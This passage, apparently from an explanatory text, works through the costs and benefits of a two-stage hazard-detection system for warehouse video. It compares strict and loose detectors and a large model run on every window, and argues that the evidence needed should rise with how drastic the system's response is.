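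A two-stage system reduces false alarms because both models have to be wrong to raise one. With the strict detector from the warehouse example, 5% of harmless windows reach the large model. If the large model wrongly confirms 1% of those, the overall false-alarm rate is 0.05%, or five false alarms per real hazard. The true figure would probably be higher, since the detector passes on the harmless windows that look most dangerous.

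### When is a closer look worth it?

Closer watching is worth paying for when

extra hazards caught × harm avoided per hazard > extra computing cost + extra false alarms × cost per false alarm

In the warehouse, one hazard per 10,000 windows comes to 2.88 a day. Suppose one hazard in 100 would cause an injury costing $50,000, and a timely alarm prevents half of these injuries. Each hazard caught is then worth $250. If a false alarm costs $2 of someone's time, the three setups compare as follows:

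| Setup | Harm avoided per day | Computing | False alarms | Net benefit per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict detector, then large model | $518 | $37 | 14, costing $29 | $452 |
| Loose detector, then large model | $564 | $141 | 58, costing $115 | $308 |
| Large model on every window | $576 | $691 | 288, costing $576 | −$691 |

The strict detector is the best choice here, although it misses the most hazards. Switching to the loose detector avoids another $46 of harm but costs an extra $190. If each hazard caught were worth $5,000 instead, the loose detector would be the better choice.

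Even if computing were free, running the large model on every window wouldn't be justified, because the cost of the model's false alarms would cancel out the entire benefit. Reducing the false-alarm rate would help more than making computing cheaper.

The same rule applies to deciding whether to check a single window with the large model. Each call costs 2.4 cents and carries a 1% chance of a $2 false alarm, for an expected cost of 4.4 cents. If the window contains a hazard, the call has an 80% chance of avoiding $250 of harm, an expected saving of $200. The call is therefore worthwhile when the chance of a hazard is above about one in 4,500. An average window, at one in 10,000, falls below that threshold, but a slightly suspicious one may exceed it.

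These calculations give every false alarm the same weight. But people who receive too many begin to ignore them, so real warnings prevent less harm. The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the system responds. An unnecessary closer look costs a few cents, an unnecessary stop delays a warehouse robot by a few seconds, and unnecessary emergency braking on a motorway can cause a crash. A system should therefore need little evidence to take more frames, more evidence to sound an alarm, and the most to brake hard at speed.
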